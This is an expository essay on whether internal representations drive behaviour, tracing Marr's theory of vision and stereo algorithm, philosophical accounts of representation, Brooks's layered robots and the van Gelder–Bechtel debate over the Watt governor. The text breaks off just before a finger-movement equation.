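# Do internal representations drive behaviour, in brains and in neural networks?

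## Marr's account of vision and the assumptions behind it, 1976–1982

An internal representation is a state inside a system, such as a pattern of firing in a group of nerve cells, that carries information about something else and that the system uses because it carries that information. Computational theories of mind explain seeing, remembering and deciding as making and transforming such states. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have adopted the term for the numerical values inside a network, which often vary with recognisable features of the input. In both fields, a scientist can find an internal state that closely matches some fact about the world and still not know whether that state helps produce the behaviour or merely accompanies it.

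The British neuroscientist David Marr (1945–1980), who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed an influential account of vision. His book *Vision*, published posthumously in 1982, describes seeing as constructing a series of representations, each computed from the one before. Critics later identified three assumptions in this account. The first is that processing is feed-forward, meaning that signals pass through successive stages from input to output and never return to an earlier one. In recurrent processing, signals do return to the same stage or an earlier one. The second is that scientists can study cognition apart from its behavioural context, meaning the task, movement, goals and surroundings in which the system is acting. The third is that representations drive cognition, so that what a person or animal does depends on what its internal states represent.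 Valerie Gray Hardcastle and Kiah Hardcastle combined objections to all three into a single challenge in 2015, though others had disputed each assumption earlier.

One of the three assumptions can be false while the others are true. For example, a system with many feedback loops may still rely on representations, and a strictly feed-forward system may work only while the animal is moving. It is also unclear whether Marr held all three in the form his critics dispute. His work on stereo vision is the best place to check.

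### Why describing cells was not enough

Marr began with theories of brain circuits and turned to vision partly because those theories disappointed him. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book, Marr (1982) recalls the optimism of the 1950s and 1960s, when physiologists had learned to record from single nerve cells and seemed close to explaining perception with them. The model case was the frog's retina, where Horace Barlow had found that one type of ganglion cell fired most vigorously when he moved a small black disc rapidly to and fro in front of the eye. The same stimulus made an intact frog turn, jump and snap, and Barlow suggested that the cells were "bug detectors". By 1972 he was arguing that a description of what each nerve cell transmits to others, and how it responds to them, is enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system.

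Decoding and intervention are two methods for connecting an internal state with behaviour. Decoding means predicting some fact from internal activity. For example, an observer could predict from the ganglion cell's firing that a small dark object is moving in front of the eye and that the frog is about to snap. Intervention means changing the internal state from outside to see whether the behaviour changes. Barlow's argument, as Marr quotes it, rests on a match between what excites the cell and what excites the frog. This match makes it likely that the cells lie on the causal path from eye to jump, but the argument does not include a test in which someone alters the cell's firing while the disc stays the same.

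Marr argued that finding the proverbial grandmother cell, which fires only when one's grandmother comes into view, would establish only that such a cell exists. It would not explain why the brain has one, or how a brain could build one out of the cells that physiologists already knew. He thought an explanation of vision had to be good enough to program, and he judged his own 1969 theory of the cerebellum by the same standard. According to that theory, each of the cerebellum's 15 million Purkinje cells could learn more than 200 patterns. Even if this was correct, it did not explain how to program a mechanical arm.

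Psychologists had their own reasons to start taking representations seriously. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of line drawings of simple solid objects and timed how long they took to decide whether the two objects differed only by a rotation. The time rose linearly with the angle between the objects, as though people were gradually rotating a mental description of one until it matched the other. Marr called this interpretation controversial, but he valued the experiment because it made psychologists ask in what form the mind represents a shape.

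### Three levels and a cash register

Marr held that fully understanding any information-processing device takes three kinds of description, and he illustrated them with a cash register. The first, which he called the level of computational theory, describes what the device computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because the rules of addition fit what a shop needs from a bill. With addition, the total does not depend on the order in which the cashier enters the goods or on how the customer sorts them into piles.

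The second level, representation and algorithm, covers the form in which the device holds its numbers and the steps it uses to combine them. One register might use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds 9. Another might use binary and reach the same total by different steps. The third level is the physical implementation, in which the digits might be positions on a metal wheel or electrical states in a circuit.

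Each level only partly determines the one below it, since many algorithms can compute the same sum and many mechanisms can carry out the same algorithm. Marr thought the top level was the most important and that physiologists had neglected it. He applied the levels to vision as a whole and to its parts. The philosopher Ron McClamrock later read them as questions one can ask about a system at any scale, rather than as three layers of the system.

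The disputed assumptions come from Marr's particular theory of vision, not from his levels of analysis. The levels are compatible with algorithms that loop and algorithms that don't, and a theorist can refer to as much of the animal's life as they like when explaining why a computation is performed.

### The stages of vision

Frances Egan, in her encyclopedia entry *Vision*, sets out Marr's sequence of representations, which starts from the retinal image, in effect a grid of light intensities. From this the visual system computes the primal sketch, which describes how intensity changes across the image. Sharp changes tend to coincide with the boundaries of objects, although a shadow or a change of surface colour can produce them too. From the primal sketch the system computes the 2.5D sketch, which records the depth and orientation of visible surfaces from the viewer's position. The final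 3D model describes an object's shape independently of the viewing direction, so that the viewer can recognise the object from a new angle.

Marr described the first step concretely. To find intensity changes, the system blurs the image with a bell-shaped filter (a Gaussian, G) and takes the second derivative of the result. He wrote the output as ∇²G∗I, where I is the array of intensities, ∗ means applying the filter across the image and ∇² is the second-derivative operator. Where brightness changes most steeply, its first derivative peaks and its second derivative passes through zero, so the places where the output crosses zero are candidates for edges. Marr took ∇²G∗I to be a precise description of what certain retinal cells compute. He also insisted that calling the zero-crossings "edges" requires further argument, because an edge is something in the physical world.

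Most of the processes up to the 2.5D sketch are data-driven, meaning that they work on the contents of the image without help from beliefs about particular objects. Marr advocated "squeezing every ounce of information out of the image" before the theorist brings in other knowledge. Separate modules, some of them running in parallel, recover depth from motion, from shading and from the difference between the two eyes' images. The viewer's beliefs do not alter what these modules do. Stored knowledge and goals enter only after the 2.5D sketch, when the task is to recognise or handle an object, and Egan notes that Marr's proposals about this stage were sketchy. *On the Purpose of Low-level Vision*, an early memo by Marr, states that low-level vision should encode all the useful information in the image in symbols, and that later processes should have access only to that symbolic description.

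Marr's account partly fits the second assumption, that cognition can be studied apart from behavioural context. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, point out that the "why" in Marr's top level always refers to the environment. A computation that detects edges succeeds because, in our world, light intensity changes sharply at the boundaries of objects. The environment here means general, lasting facts, such as that matter holds together and most surfaces are smooth. Early vision, as Marr first described it, hardly depends on what the animal is trying to do at the moment or how it is moving.

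### The 1976 stereo algorithm

We can most easily judge whether Marr thought of processing as feed-forward from his work on stereo vision, the problem on which he worked out his method in most detail. The two eyes see a scene from slightly different positions, so a given point falls on slightly different places in the two images. The brain can estimate depth from this difference, called disparity. To measure disparity, it must first establish which element of the left image corresponds to which element of the right.

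Matching the two eyes' images is hard because the matches are ambiguous. If each eye sees four identical dots, there are sixteen possible pairings, of which four are correct and twelve are false targets. The psychologist Béla Julesz had shown in 1960 that people can solve this problem without any other cue. He generated a square of random dots for one eye and a copy for the other. In the copy, he shifted a central patch sideways and filled the gap with new random dots. Neither picture alone contains a visible shape, but when each eye views one of them, people clearly see a square floating in front of the background.

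Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, started from two facts about the physical world. A point on a surface has only one position at a time, and matter comes in objects whose surfaces are mostly smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. The first fact gives a uniqueness rule for matching the left and right images, which is that each element of an image gets at most one disparity. The second gives a continuity rule, which is that disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere, because object boundaries take up only a small fraction of an image. The uniqueness rule does not work on raw points of light. In Marr and Poggio's example of a goldfish in a bowl, many points in the image receive light from both the fish and the glass. A sharp change of intensity usually comes from only one of them, so the matching has to operate on something like the primal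 sketch.

The algorithm puts a simple cell at every possible match. One can picture the cells as a stack of flat layers, one layer for each disparity. An active cell stands for the claim that there is a surface at this place in the image and at this depth. All the cells then update together, round after round. In the memo of June 1976 that preceded the article, Marr and Poggio give a rule that, in slightly simpler notation, reads:

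Cₙ₊₁(x, y, d) = σ[ (sum of Cₙ over S) − ε × (sum of Cₙ over O) + C₀(x, y, d) ]

Cₙ(x, y, d) is the state of the cell for image position (x, y) and disparity d after n rounds, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive. The first sum counts the active cells in S, a small disc of neighbouring cells in the same layer. This implements the continuity rule, because a match gains support when nearby matches have the same depth. O is the set of cells on the two lines of sight through the cell, one from each eye. These cells represent rival matches for the same element of the left or right image, and subtracting their states implements the uniqueness rule. The constant ε sets how strongly rivals inhibit one another. C₀(x, y, d) is the cell's initial state, which the two images determine. At the start, every possible match within the range of disparities is active, including the false ones. The rule adds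 C₀ again in each round, so the images continue to influence the calculation. The function σ turns the total into a value between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, it is a threshold that gives 1 for totals above a set value and 0 for totals below it.

In their demonstration, Marr and Poggio set the threshold at 3, ε at 2 and the diameter of the disc at 5. The following examples use invented counts to show how the rule works with these values. One cell that the images switched on has nine active neighbours in its layer and two active rivals. Its total is 9 − (2 × 2) + 1 = 6, which exceeds 3, so it stays on. Another cell that the images switched on has four active neighbours and three active rivals. Its total is 4 − (2 × 3) + 1 = −1, so it goes off. A third cell received nothing from the images, but has eight active neighbours and no active rivals. Its total is 8, so it comes on.

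Marr and Poggio ran the network on random-dot pictures, using seven layers, one for each disparity from −3 to +3 pixels. When dots filled half the picture, the initial state was a jumble, but by the fourteenth round the network had settled and the layered shape hidden in the dots stood out. With an added mechanism that adjusted the threshold to the average activity, the network also handled a picture with a dot density of only 5 per cent, and filled in areas without dots. In *Analysis of a Cooperative Stereo Algorithm*, Marr, Palm and Poggio later derived the conditions under which the solution is stable.

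This is recurrent processing by the plain definition, because one cell supports its neighbour in one round, the neighbour supports it in the next, and signals keep returning to the stage they came from. "Recurrence and nonlinearity are necessary", Marr and Poggio wrote, for an algorithm that does not break down into a sum of separate local operations. In *Cooperative Stereo Matching Using Static and Dynamic Image Features*, Mahowald and Delbrück distinguish two sets of connections in the analog silicon chip they built to implement the algorithm. Feed-forward connections from two artificial retinas drive the cells wherever the images contain similar features, and feedback connections among the cells suppress the false matches. Processing runs in order from the images to the matching network to a depth map, and the loop is within the matching network.

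A brain could carry out a looping algorithm without using loops itself. *Stereopsis without correspondence* compares the activity of disparity sensors that receive only feed-forward input with their activity once recurrent connections are added, and notes that the second pattern could equally be the activity of a higher brain area that receives weighted input from these sensors. Similarly, fourteen rounds of the 1976 rule could be laid out as fourteen successive sheets of cells, each driving the next. This feed-forward version would give the same result but would need fourteen times as many cells. Whether a brain uses loops is a question about Marr's third level, and answering it requires recordings. Marr and Poggio said that the relevance of cooperative algorithms to the brain remained open.

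### A loop through the eyes

Three years later, Marr and Poggio (1979) offered a different theory for human vision in *A computational theory of human stereo vision*. They observed that no cooperative stereo algorithm, including their own, had been shown to work on natural images. These algorithms also didn't explain why some people can still fuse the two pictures when one is 15 per cent larger, or why people tolerate severe blurring of one image. Nor did they explain why eye movements appear to matter for human stereo vision, since the 1976 network could in principle do without them.

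In the new theory, each image passes through filters of several sizes. The coarse filters give rough disparities over a wide range, and the fine filters give precise ones over a narrow range. The false-target problem almost disappears within each filter size, because the system considers only disparities up to about the width of the filter's central region. The coarse matches then control vergence, the turning of the two eyes toward or away from each other. As the eyes converge on a surface, its disparity shrinks until it falls within the range of the fine filters. The system stores each match in a memory, the 2.5D sketch, so it never has to match the whole image at once.

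Matching no longer has to be cooperative on this account, although Marr and Poggio allow that it still could be. The loop is now in what they call a "backwards relation" between the memory and the filters. It works through the control of eye movements and lets the viewer easily fuse any part of a surface once its depth is in the memory. Signals from the brain turn the eyes and so change what the filters receive, which is a return to an earlier stage even though the path runs outside the head. This also weakens the charge that Marr detached vision from behaviour, because the viewer's eye movements are a step in the computation.

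Marr did not hold the first assumption in its strict form. He published a recurrent algorithm in 1976 and a theory with a feedback path in 1979, and he discusses both in *Vision*. The book also has a section on how, at the last stage, deriving a 3D model interacts with recognising the object. He did hold that the representations come in a fixed order, and that knowledge and goals do not affect the early ones. His account is therefore compatible with loops among the cells that match the two eyes' images, but evidence that beliefs or expectations change the primal sketch would count against it. Shimon Ullman, a former student of Marr's, writes in his foreword to the 2010 edition of *Vision* that signals from higher visual areas appear to have significant effects on the primary visual cortex, which may make that area less autonomous than Marr suggested.

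### What a representation has to do

The remaining assumption, that representations drive cognition, is harder to test because people mean different things by "representation". The term becomes usable if we define a representation as an internal state that carries information about something, that the system uses because it carries that information, and that can be wrong. Its content is what it is about, or what it represents as true.

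A cell in the 1976 network meets all three, at least on a natural reading. Once the network has settled, the cell's activity carries information about whether there is a surface at a certain depth. Other cells, and the final depth map, depend on that activity. It can also be wrong, as when a false target is active at the start or when the network fills in a surface where the scene has none. Egan gives an example of error in another of Marr's modules, which computes shape from motion by assuming that bodies are rigid. Marr based this module on Ullman's proof that three views of four points not in one plane are enough to determine a rigid body's three-dimensional shape. Given a mass of jelly wobbling through space, the module will probably compute the wrong shape, which other modules, working from shading or disparity, can then correct.

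Some psychologists denied that vision needs internal representations. James Gibson held that the light reaching a moving observer already contains all the information the observer needs, and that the visual system picks it up without inference or memory, resonating to it like a tuning fork. Egan objects that the comparison is little more than a metaphor, because Gibson never described a mechanism for picking up the information. But she acknowledges that Gibson thought the brain does something complicated, and that he doubted only whether psychology should describe it in terms of representations.

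An internal state that has a content and causes behaviour may still not cause it because of that content. The philosopher Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), illustrates this with a singer whose high note shatters a glass. The sung word has a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the pitch and loudness, and it would have broken if the word had meant something else or nothing. Dretske proposed asking how the state came to have its effect. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room cools, and the bending closes a switch. But an engineer connected the strip to the furnace because its bending indicates temperature, so what the bending indicates explains why the strip controls the furnace at all. In animals, Dretske thought, learning can do what the engineer did, by giving an internal state control over a movement because of what the state indicates.

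William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that anyone who calls a state a representation has to say what job it does in the system as a representation, beyond passing an effect along. A gun's firing pin responds reliably to the trigger, so it carries information about the trigger, and it sets off the cartridge. Yet calling the pin a representation of the trigger adds nothing to the explanation of how guns work. If a nerve cell that responds to edges does no more than the pin does, calling it a representation of edges adds nothing to the explanation of vision either.

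It is disputed whether the contents in Marr's own theory pass that test. Egan has argued elsewhere that they do not. On her view, as Shagrir and Bechtel report it, the top level of Marr's theory specifies only a mathematical function. It does not matter to the computation that the inputs stand for light intensities, and talk of content is a "gloss" that links the mathematics to the everyday fact that we see edges. Shagrir and Bechtel agree with her about the contents but think she leaves out the environment. They imagine surroundings in which every surface is so spiky that disparity jumps almost everywhere. A visual system that computed the same function there would not find the correct matches, so an explanation of why the computation counts as seeing depth has to mention smooth surfaces as well as the function. A defender of content could go further and say that the cells excite their neighbours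 in the same layer because those neighbours stand for nearby patches at the same depth. Egan would reply that the pattern of connections is the only cause, whatever we take the cells to stand for. The two sides could agree completely about what each cell does and still disagree about what an explanation should include.

### Two units that carry the same information

Experiments can answer the weaker question of whether a state causes the behaviour at all, and a very small network shows why decoding alone cannot answer it. The network has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, which always agree in ordinary use, like two light sensors facing the same lamp. The first of its two hidden units copies the first input, and the second copies the second input. The output copies the second hidden unit and has no connection to the first.

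| Inputs | What the experimenter does | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | Sets the first unit to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | Sets the second unit to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | Covers the second sensor | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who only watches the network will find that the first unit predicts the output perfectly, so P(output = 1 | first unit = 1) = 1. If an experimenter sets the first unit to 1 regardless of the lamp, the output still follows the second unit. When the lamp is on half the time, P(output = 1 | do(first unit = 1)) is therefore 1/2, where "do" marks a value that someone has imposed. For the second unit, both probabilities are 1. As long as the inputs agree, observation alone cannot distinguish the two units. The first unit carries information that the system does not use, so by the definition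 above it is not a representation for this system.

An intervention that has no effect can also mislead. If the network is rewired so that the output is 1 whenever at least one hidden unit is 1, setting the first unit to 0 with the lamp on does nothing, because the second unit keeps the output at 1. With the lamp off, setting the first unit to 1 changes the output to 1. An experimenter who tried only the first intervention would wrongly conclude that the unit does not affect the output.

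In the original wiring, the second unit passes the test because it carries information about the lamp and causes the output. If Dretske is right, whether it causes the output because it carries that information depends on how the connection was made. If an engineer or a training procedure made the connection because the unit follows the lamp, then the unit misrepresents the lamp when the second sensor jams and the output comes on in the dark. If someone soldered the wire at random, the same events would occur, but the unit would not be misrepresenting the lamp.

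## McClamrock, Brooks and van Gelder on minds in their surroundings, 1986–1998

Someone who examined only the second unit in that small network could not tell whether it misrepresents the lamp when its sensor jams, because that depends on the lamp and on why somebody made the connection, which are both outside the unit. Between 1986 and 1998, several philosophers and engineers argued that the same is true of minds in general, and that psychologists had gone wrong by studying the mind apart from the world it acts in. They disagreed about how much of the older view to give up. Ron McClamrock, a philosopher at the University at Albany, still held that the mind processes information, and rejected only the idea that this processing can be described without mentioning the surroundings. Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, rejected the central model of the world that most roboticists thought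 a machine needed. The philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed that cognition might not need representations at all.

### McClamrock's objection to three levels

In *Marr's Three Levels*, McClamrock (1991) starts from the fact that we can explain a complicated system's behaviour at several levels of detail. A computer doing the accounts is also, at successively finer levels, running a program in a language such as Lisp, following machine instructions, and switching circuits on and off. Each coarser explanation leaves out how the smaller parts do their jobs, and it is a good explanation as long as its assumptions about how they behave are nearly true. For example, a circuit still counts as an adder if it makes errors only with astronomically large numbers, but probably not if it makes errors with anything above 7.

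His second premise is that what a part does for a system depends on where it is. In a carburettor, which mixes air and fuel for an engine, the same flap valve is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. Researchers therefore need some idea of what the whole system does before they can tell which details matter. For example, the resonant frequency of the heart's chambers would matter if the heart's function were to make noise.

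The third premise is that a theorist can put a part in context without changing the size of the parts. Assembly language, for example, replaces the raw numbers that a processor works on with short names, nearly one for one. The names add context by showing whether a number is serving as a command or as data, but the units of description are as small as before.

McClamrock objects that Marr's step from the top level to the middle one changes the degree of detail and the context together. A theorist might first say that a cash register does addition, then describe how it handles digits. The second description divides the task into smaller steps, but it is also about marks that stand for numbers instead of the numbers themselves. McClamrock finds the same confusion in the work of the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who distinguished semantic, symbolic and biological levels.

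He then considers what the claim that there are three levels could mean. If it counts the layers of organisation in an actual mind, it implies that minds do not contain nested layers of processing. That is an empirical claim for which nobody had given good evidence, and Herbert Simon had argued that evolution should produce nested systems. If the levels differ only in how much context they include, the scheme leaves out the fact that a procedure is more detailed than the task it performs. If they differ in both context and detail, the scheme obscures the fact that a theorist can change one without the other, and can divide a system into smaller parts many times over.

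McClamrock proposes replacing the three levels with as many algorithmic levels as research finds in each system. The brain could have none, as some philosophers believe, or many. At every such level, a researcher can ask how the structure works in its own terms, what its parts contribute to the larger system, and what carries out its simplest operations. What carries them out need not be physical, because one program can run on top of another.

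McClamrock explains why there are only three perspectives, when one might expect five because a theorist can move up or down in either detail or context. An algorithm already describes symbols purely by their form, so the theorist has no context left to remove until they have divided the steps further. In the other direction, a theorist cannot tell which small parts to group into larger ones without first knowing what the parts are for.

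In Marr's stereo network, for example, adding up the neighbours' activity is a single, simple operation at the level of its cells. If nerve cells in a brain carried out this algorithm, a physiologist could still ask how a cell does the addition. The answer might involve further processing within the cell that deserves its own algorithmic description.

So there need not be one true level of representation, and McClamrock thinks the belief that there must be one had already caused a pointless quarrel. In 1985 James McClelland and David Rumelhart were defending connectionist models, which explain cognition with networks of simple units whose connections change through learning. Donald Broadbent replied that conventional psychological theories describe the mind's algorithm, and that such networks only implement it. McClelland and Rumelhart insisted that their own models were the algorithm. McClamrock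 thinks both sides could be right, because a network might carry out the basic operations of a program that works on symbols. Anyone asking whether representations drive behaviour therefore has to specify the level, because patterns across many units might stand for something recognisable even if single units do not.

McClamrock's criticism may fit Pylyshyn better than Marr. Kersten, West and Brook, in *Leveling the Field*, read Marr's levels as a way of sorting an investigator's questions, whereas Pylyshyn used levels to make claims about how cognition is organised. If they are right, McClamrock agrees with Marr about what the levels are, and adds that the same questions arise again at each finer degree of detail.

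### Information processing that depends on the world

The 1991 paper applies the point about context to valves, genes and computer instructions, and McClamrock (1995), in *Existential Cognition*, extends it to the whole mind. He accepts that the mind is a kind of computational system, but denies that its operations can therefore be described independently of their relation to the outside world. He is arguing against internalists, who think that psychology should explain behaviour only by states that can be described without mentioning anything outside the person. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this policy "methodological solipsism".

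In one of the book's examples, two people on different planets are identical, molecule for molecule. Each planet has a city called Cleveland, and each person says, "I want to go to Cleveland." They take different routes and arrive in different cities. McClamrock thinks that what each person is thinking about helps explain where that person goes, even though nothing inside their heads differs when they speak. If he is right, the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and can still explain behaviour.

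Much of the rest of the book concerns how creatures with limited time and memory act sensibly. A robot that moves a cup has to work out which of its many beliefs the movement has made false, and it cannot check them all. Researchers in artificial intelligence call this the frame problem. McClamrock answers that animals are built to exploit certain regularities in their surroundings. This reduces how much they have to compute, so they can act sensibly without reasoning perfectly about every eventuality.

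He also argues that a module doesn't have to be sealed off from the rest of the system, the way Marr's early visual modules are sealed off from the viewer's beliefs. A system can count as a module if something outside it controls what information reaches it, which keeps its own search small. Early vision could then have modules despite the signals from higher visual areas that Ullman considered significant, though it wouldn't be purely data-driven.

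One reviewer objected to the example of the twins. The two travellers end up in different places partly because they started in different places, and they would do so even if all their thoughts along the way were alike in every respect that does not depend on their surroundings. The different destinations therefore don't show that a difference in content caused anything. This objection seems right. The example shows that we describe the two journeys differently, and an internalist can accept that.

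The same reviewer objected to McClamrock's use of "screening off", a test of causal relevance. Suppose that an insect's colour hides it from birds, and several different sets of genes can produce this colour. Once we know the colour, knowing the genes does not help us predict whether a bird will spot the insect. McClamrock concluded that the colour is causally relevant to survival and the genes are not. But the genes cause the colour, and the colour protects the insect, so both are causes of survival, at different points on one path. This mistake would be serious in a study of internal states. The last area in a chain of brain areas might predict a movement so well that the earlier ones add nothing to the prediction, yet changing an earlier one could still change the movement.

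Don Ross (1997), in a critical notice titled *Ron McClamrock, Existential Cognition*, complained that the book's discussion of Marr overlooks earlier philosophical work, including two articles by Egan, on whether Marr's theory depends on the environment. The omission matters because McClamrock needed to answer Egan's purely mathematical reading of Marr's top level before he could use Marr's theory to support his own view.

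These objections do little to weaken the book's practical argument. The reviewer who rejected the twins example accepted that animals exploit their surroundings to save effort, but replied that an internalist could accept this too. How a mind came to work well is a separate question from whether its thoughts get their content from outside. The practical argument is probably more useful to a scientist who wants to explain behaviour. It implies that someone who leaves out the surroundings will overestimate how much the brain has to compute.

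### Brooks's layered robots

In many mobile robots of the 1970s and early 1980s, a perception program built a model of the room from sensor readings, a planner used the model to choose a series of actions, and a controller carried them out. Every action had to wait for the model, and any error in the model affected every later step. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, argued that the design of ordinary computers had strongly influenced models of thought, and that intelligence in animals is completely different.

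Brooks's *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986) divides a robot's control system by activity, instead of into perceiving, planning and acting. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things. The next makes it wander, and another makes it head for distant places that look reachable. Each layer has its own connections from sensors to motors. An engineer gets the lowest layer working in a real room before adding the next. Each new layer can override some of the signals in the layers below it.

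Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors that measured the distance to the nearest object in each direction. One small program stopped the robot if there was something directly ahead. Another treated every echo as a force pushing the robot away, with nearer objects pushing harder, and added the forces together. If the total was large enough, the robot turned and drove in the direction of the push. With only this obstacle-avoiding layer running, Allen stood still in the middle of an empty room and retreated when people walked up to it. The wandering layer chose a new direction every ten seconds or so, treated it as a pull, and added it to the push from the obstacles. The result replaced the turning command from the layer below. If the wandering layer failed, the robot still avoided collisions.

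A later robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. One of its programs drove it toward anything that looked like a table, and another turned it to face anything that looked like a can. Neither sent a message to the arm, whose own program began to reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed when something between the fingers interrupted an infrared beam. Each step changed the robot's situation in a way that set off the next, so Herbert did not need a stored plan or a record of its progress. Brooks described this approach as using the world as its own model, because a robot that can look again at any moment needs to remember less.

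Brooks objected to a single, objective model of the world in which every object has its own entry, but he allowed that a layer could contain a partial model of whatever mattered to its own activity. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he called representation "the wrong unit of abstraction in building the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems". Rapaport points out in his course notes, *Brooks*, that this wording may leave room for representations in language, problem solving, reasoning and memory. Brooks later protested that critics had misread him as wanting no representation at all, a reply quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*.

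Allen's sonar readings satisfy the definition of a representation given earlier. They carry information about distance, which is why the steering programs use them. They can also be wrong, since a smooth wall at an angle may reflect the sound away from the sensor, so that the robot receives no echo. Brooks might have replied that the numbers passing between his programs mean nothing by themselves, and that an observer can interpret them only by looking at the programs that send and receive them. But the same is true of any representation whose content depends on how a system uses it, including the cells in Marr's stereo network.

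The robots showed that a machine can move about and collect things in an ordinary office without first combining all its information in one place, but an animal might still use a central model. One team that tried letting the programs in its own controller communicate through the world reported that this rarely helped, because very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. A robot that has just picked up a can and a robot that is about to put one down may receive almost the same signals from their sensors. To act differently, they need some internal record of what they are doing.

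### The Watt governor

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), van Gelder took an example from the history of engineering. A steam engine that drives factory machinery has to run at a steady speed, even though the steam pressure and the load keep changing. Van Gelder first imagined solving this problem with a computer, which would measure the speed of the engine's flywheel and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate how much the pressure should change, work out how far to adjust the valve, adjust it and start again. This device computes with representations in a sequence of steps.

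James Watt's solution in the eighteenth century was the centrifugal governor, which he adapted from windmills. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each of which has a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and the arms rise, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve. The engine then slows, the arms fall and the valve opens again. Van Gelder gives the motion of the arms as

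d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

Here θ is the angle between each arm and the spindle, and d²θ/dt² is its acceleration. The engine's speed is ω and n is the gearing between engine and spindle, so nω is the spindle's speed. The first term on the right represents the tendency of the spinning balls to swing outward. The second represents gravity, which pulls the arms down; g is the strength of gravity and l is the length of an arm. The third represents friction at the hinges, which always opposes the movement; r is the amount of friction and dθ/dt is how fast the angle is changing.

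At a steady speed the arms settle at an angle where the first two terms cancel, which gives cos θ = g/(l n²ω²). If the arms are half a metre long and the spindle turns at the same rate as the engine, the angle is about 38 degrees at 5 radians per second (about 48 turns a minute) and about 57 degrees at 6 radians per second. Below roughly 4.4 radians per second the arms hang straight down, so the angle no longer distinguishes one speed from another.

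That equation describes only half of the system. A second equation describes how the engine's speed, ω, changes with the valve setting, which depends on the angle θ. The speed and the angle therefore affect each other continuously and at the same time. Van Gelder thought this relationship might be a better model of how a brain, a body and an environment interact than a computer that reads a measurement, calculates and issues a command.

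Everyone in the dispute agrees that the arm angle affects the engine. If an engineer held the arms up by hand, the valve would close and the engine would slow, whatever its speed had been. They disagree about whether the angle represents the speed. Van Gelder accepted that a representation is a state that stands in for something else and so lets the system behave appropriately toward it, but he denied that the arm angle is one.

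### Bechtel's reply

William Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, argued that the angle of the governor's arms meets van Gelder's own condition for being a representation. On Bechtel's account, every representation has a user. A state represents the speed of a flywheel if it carries information about that speed for another part of the system, which uses the state because it carries that information. In the governor, the valve uses the arm angle in this way.

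Van Gelder had observed that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, so the concept seemed to add nothing. Bechtel answered that the test is whether the explanation relies on one state standing in for another, whatever words it uses. The governor has three parts that work on different physical principles. Steam pressure turns the flywheel against the load, rotation lifts the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. The flywheel's speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that could. Bechtel thinks one has to know this to understand why the governor works. People rarely say so because the device is so simple that they see it at once.

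Van Gelder also pointed out that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough to make one represent the other. Bechtel agreed, which is why he required a user. But van Gelder also denied that the two properly correlate, because the arms lag behind the engine except when the speed is steady. Suppose a heavier load suddenly slows the engine from 6 radians per second to 5. For a moment the arms are still near 57 degrees, the angle that belongs to the old speed, and the valve is still responding to that angle. To Bechtel, the angle briefly misrepresents the speed. Since anything that can represent can also misrepresent, the lag does not count against his view.

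Van Gelder thought his deepest argument was that the arm angle and engine speed in Watt's governor continuously determine each other, in a way too subtle for the notion of representation to capture. Bechtel saw no reason why a state could not stand in for something while also helping to change it. In Marr and Poggio's 1979 theory of stereo vision, for example, the rough estimate of depth that turns the eyes still represents depth, even though it is part of a feedback loop.

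Bechtel also denied that loops prevent scientists from explaining a system by its parts. He thought that researchers tend to start with a straight sequence of steps, because conscious reasoning runs that way, and add feedback when the sequence doesn't fit the facts. Biochemists first explained fermentation as a chain of reactions and later found that the products of some reactions control others. For example, the presence of the molecule ADP carries information that the cell needs more energy, and fermentation continues. The reactions depend closely on one another, but biochemists can still identify each one and describe what it contributes.

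If we accept the definition of representation used so far, Bechtel is right about the governor. The arm angle carries information about speed, Watt connected it to the valve for that reason, and it can be wrong. But this definition covers a great deal. Even Ramsey's firing pin would seem to qualify, since a gunsmith fits it because it responds to the trigger. In *Metaphor and Truth*, a review of Ramsey's book, Tonneau (2011) reports that Ramsey accepted only the structured representations of the computational theory of mind as fully deserving the name. Ramsey regarded many other supposed representations as receptors, or as links that merely pass on an effect. By that stricter standard, van Gelder is right that the governor does not represent speed, and a nerve cell that only responds to edges does not represent them either.

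Bechtel himself did not find the governor a particularly interesting case of representation. He suspected that van Gelder and his allies were really objecting to the format of traditional representations, which resemble sentences and stay fixed until a rule operates on them. What van Gelder wrote with Robert Port, also in 1995, lends this some support. They say that dynamical models "allow plenty of room for representation", and that a state toward which a system tends to settle, for example, could have content. They reject the idea that the rules governing the system apply to representations as such; in their models, the rules apply to numbers.

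It is also unclear how much we can learn about minds from a steam engine. In *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, Isaac argues that opponents of representation have relied too heavily on intuitions about very simple devices. He suggests comparing cognition with the MONIAC, a machine in which water flowing between tanks models a national economy. Like the governor, it works through continuous physical changes. But its water levels represent quantities such as savings and spending, and we can't explain the machine's design without saying what they represent.

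Van Gelder did have examples closer to psychology. Scott Kelso had studied people wagging their two index fingers. At low speeds people can move them either in step or in alternation, but as they speed up, the alternating pattern breaks down and the fingers fall into step. Kelso and his colleagues described this with the equation

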